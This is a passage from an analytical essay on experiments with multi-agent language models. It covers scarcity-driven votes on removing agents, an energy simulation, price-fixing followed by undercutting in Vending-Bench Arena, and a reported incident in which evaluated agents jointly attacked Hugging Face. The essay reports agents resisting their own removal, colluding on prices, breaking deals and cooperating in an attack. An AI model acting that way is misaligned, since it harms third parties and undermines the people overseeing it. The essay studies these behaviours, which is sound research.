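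Rehm then changed only what the voters read. Agents cast 5,760 votes on the same law, which removed one named member. Without an added note, they accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% of the time when the lake couldn't feed everyone. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

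Each of these notes suggests a different goal, so they change more than the prompt's wording. An agent that wants the community to survive has an instrumental reason to leave, while one that wants only its own survival has a reason to stay. The agents may therefore be voting sensibly, given goals they took from the last instruction they read. They would still be very different from the agents in the theoretical arguments, which start with a goal and keep it.

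A second test is better evidence that presentation matters. Rehm took a law from an earlier run and varied whether it removed a member immediately or in a later round. Agents approved the immediate removal 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, but approved the delayed one 55% of the time. When shown a one-sentence summary of the delayed law, two-thirds mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it. Uncertainty about who would have to leave may explain part of the gap, but approval of the delayed removal was still 33% when the ballot named the future victim.

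Some of the other results look like imitation of human ideas about fairness. Support for removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that removal required evidence and a prior warning, neither of which this law provided, but by only 10 points when they were told that the peer would not survive.

Rehm didn't test a lone agent in the fishery. It would have had nobody to remove, but its catches would have shown whether the model could manage the lake at all. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, also didn't test an agent alone. They put five small models together in a simulation where generating text uses energy, and ran each version with five random seeds. Agents told to maximise their own energy rarely chose sabotage when it was available. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, they began to donate energy to revive others, which sometimes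 led to their own shutdown.

### Sellers on the same street

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, has a solo version and a competitive version called Arena. In the solo version, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They start with $500 and aim for the highest final bank balance.

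Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the solo version, according to TechFeed. In an Arena round in July 2026, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as the competition result, but that figure matches the solo average.) The lower Arena balance is weak evidence about the model's goals, because sellers at the same location have to share customers and because it comes from one round, while the solo figure is an average of five solo runs.

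The models' behavior toward one another is more informative. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

Each seller has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent makes 64 cents on every bottle sold, almost three times as much, until the others respond.

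The best explanation here is an instrumental reason that comes from the other agents, since a lone seller has nobody to agree on prices with or to undercut. The prompt supplied the goal of making money, but the models found the means themselves. Imitation may have helped, since much has been written about cartels and how they fall apart. Futurism reported in February 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also fixed prices in the Arena, so the behaviour isn't unique to one model. It is unclear from accounts of individual rounds how often this happens.

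The $2.14 price doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned well over the whole year, because sellers who meet every day may earn more by keeping an agreement.

### Do these agents have goals of their own?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which many OpenAI agents under evaluation worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that agents given similar tasks may cooperate without being asked, so developers can't assume that agents with separate tasks will act separately.

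Agents with conflicting goals are the main difficulty for the single-agent arguments, and agents that share a task are a different case. Harris and Suo could give their gridworld agents conflicting goals by drawing reward functions at random. Researchers who use language models mostly have to put the goal in the prompt, and the model may have other tendencies from its training. When Masumori and Ikegami left the goal out, the agents' behaviour depended on the model and perhaps on a single sentence in the prompt.

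The experiments show that current models can find strategies that exist only because other agents are present, such as agreeing on a price and then breaking the agreement, and that more scarcity can make models more willing to remove others or to leave. But the rates measured in current models, including attack rates, aren't direct estimates of how often an agent with a lasting goal would do the same. Such an agent might ignore a note about community duty that changes how current models vote, or it might be patient enough to preserve a reserve that they drain.

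A better experiment would test the same model in three versions of one environment: alone, with a rival that follows a fixed script, and with a rival that adapts. The scripted rival would take up space and use resources, but the model could treat it as part of the environment. Any further change in the model's behaviour with the adaptive rival would then be due to that rival's responses, which the single-agent arguments leave out. Researchers could repeat all three versions with differently worded prompts to see which behaviour depends on the wording. Before introducing any rivals, they could also train the model towards a particular goal, as in *Shared SFT Lessons*, and check that it pursues that goal in unrelated situations.
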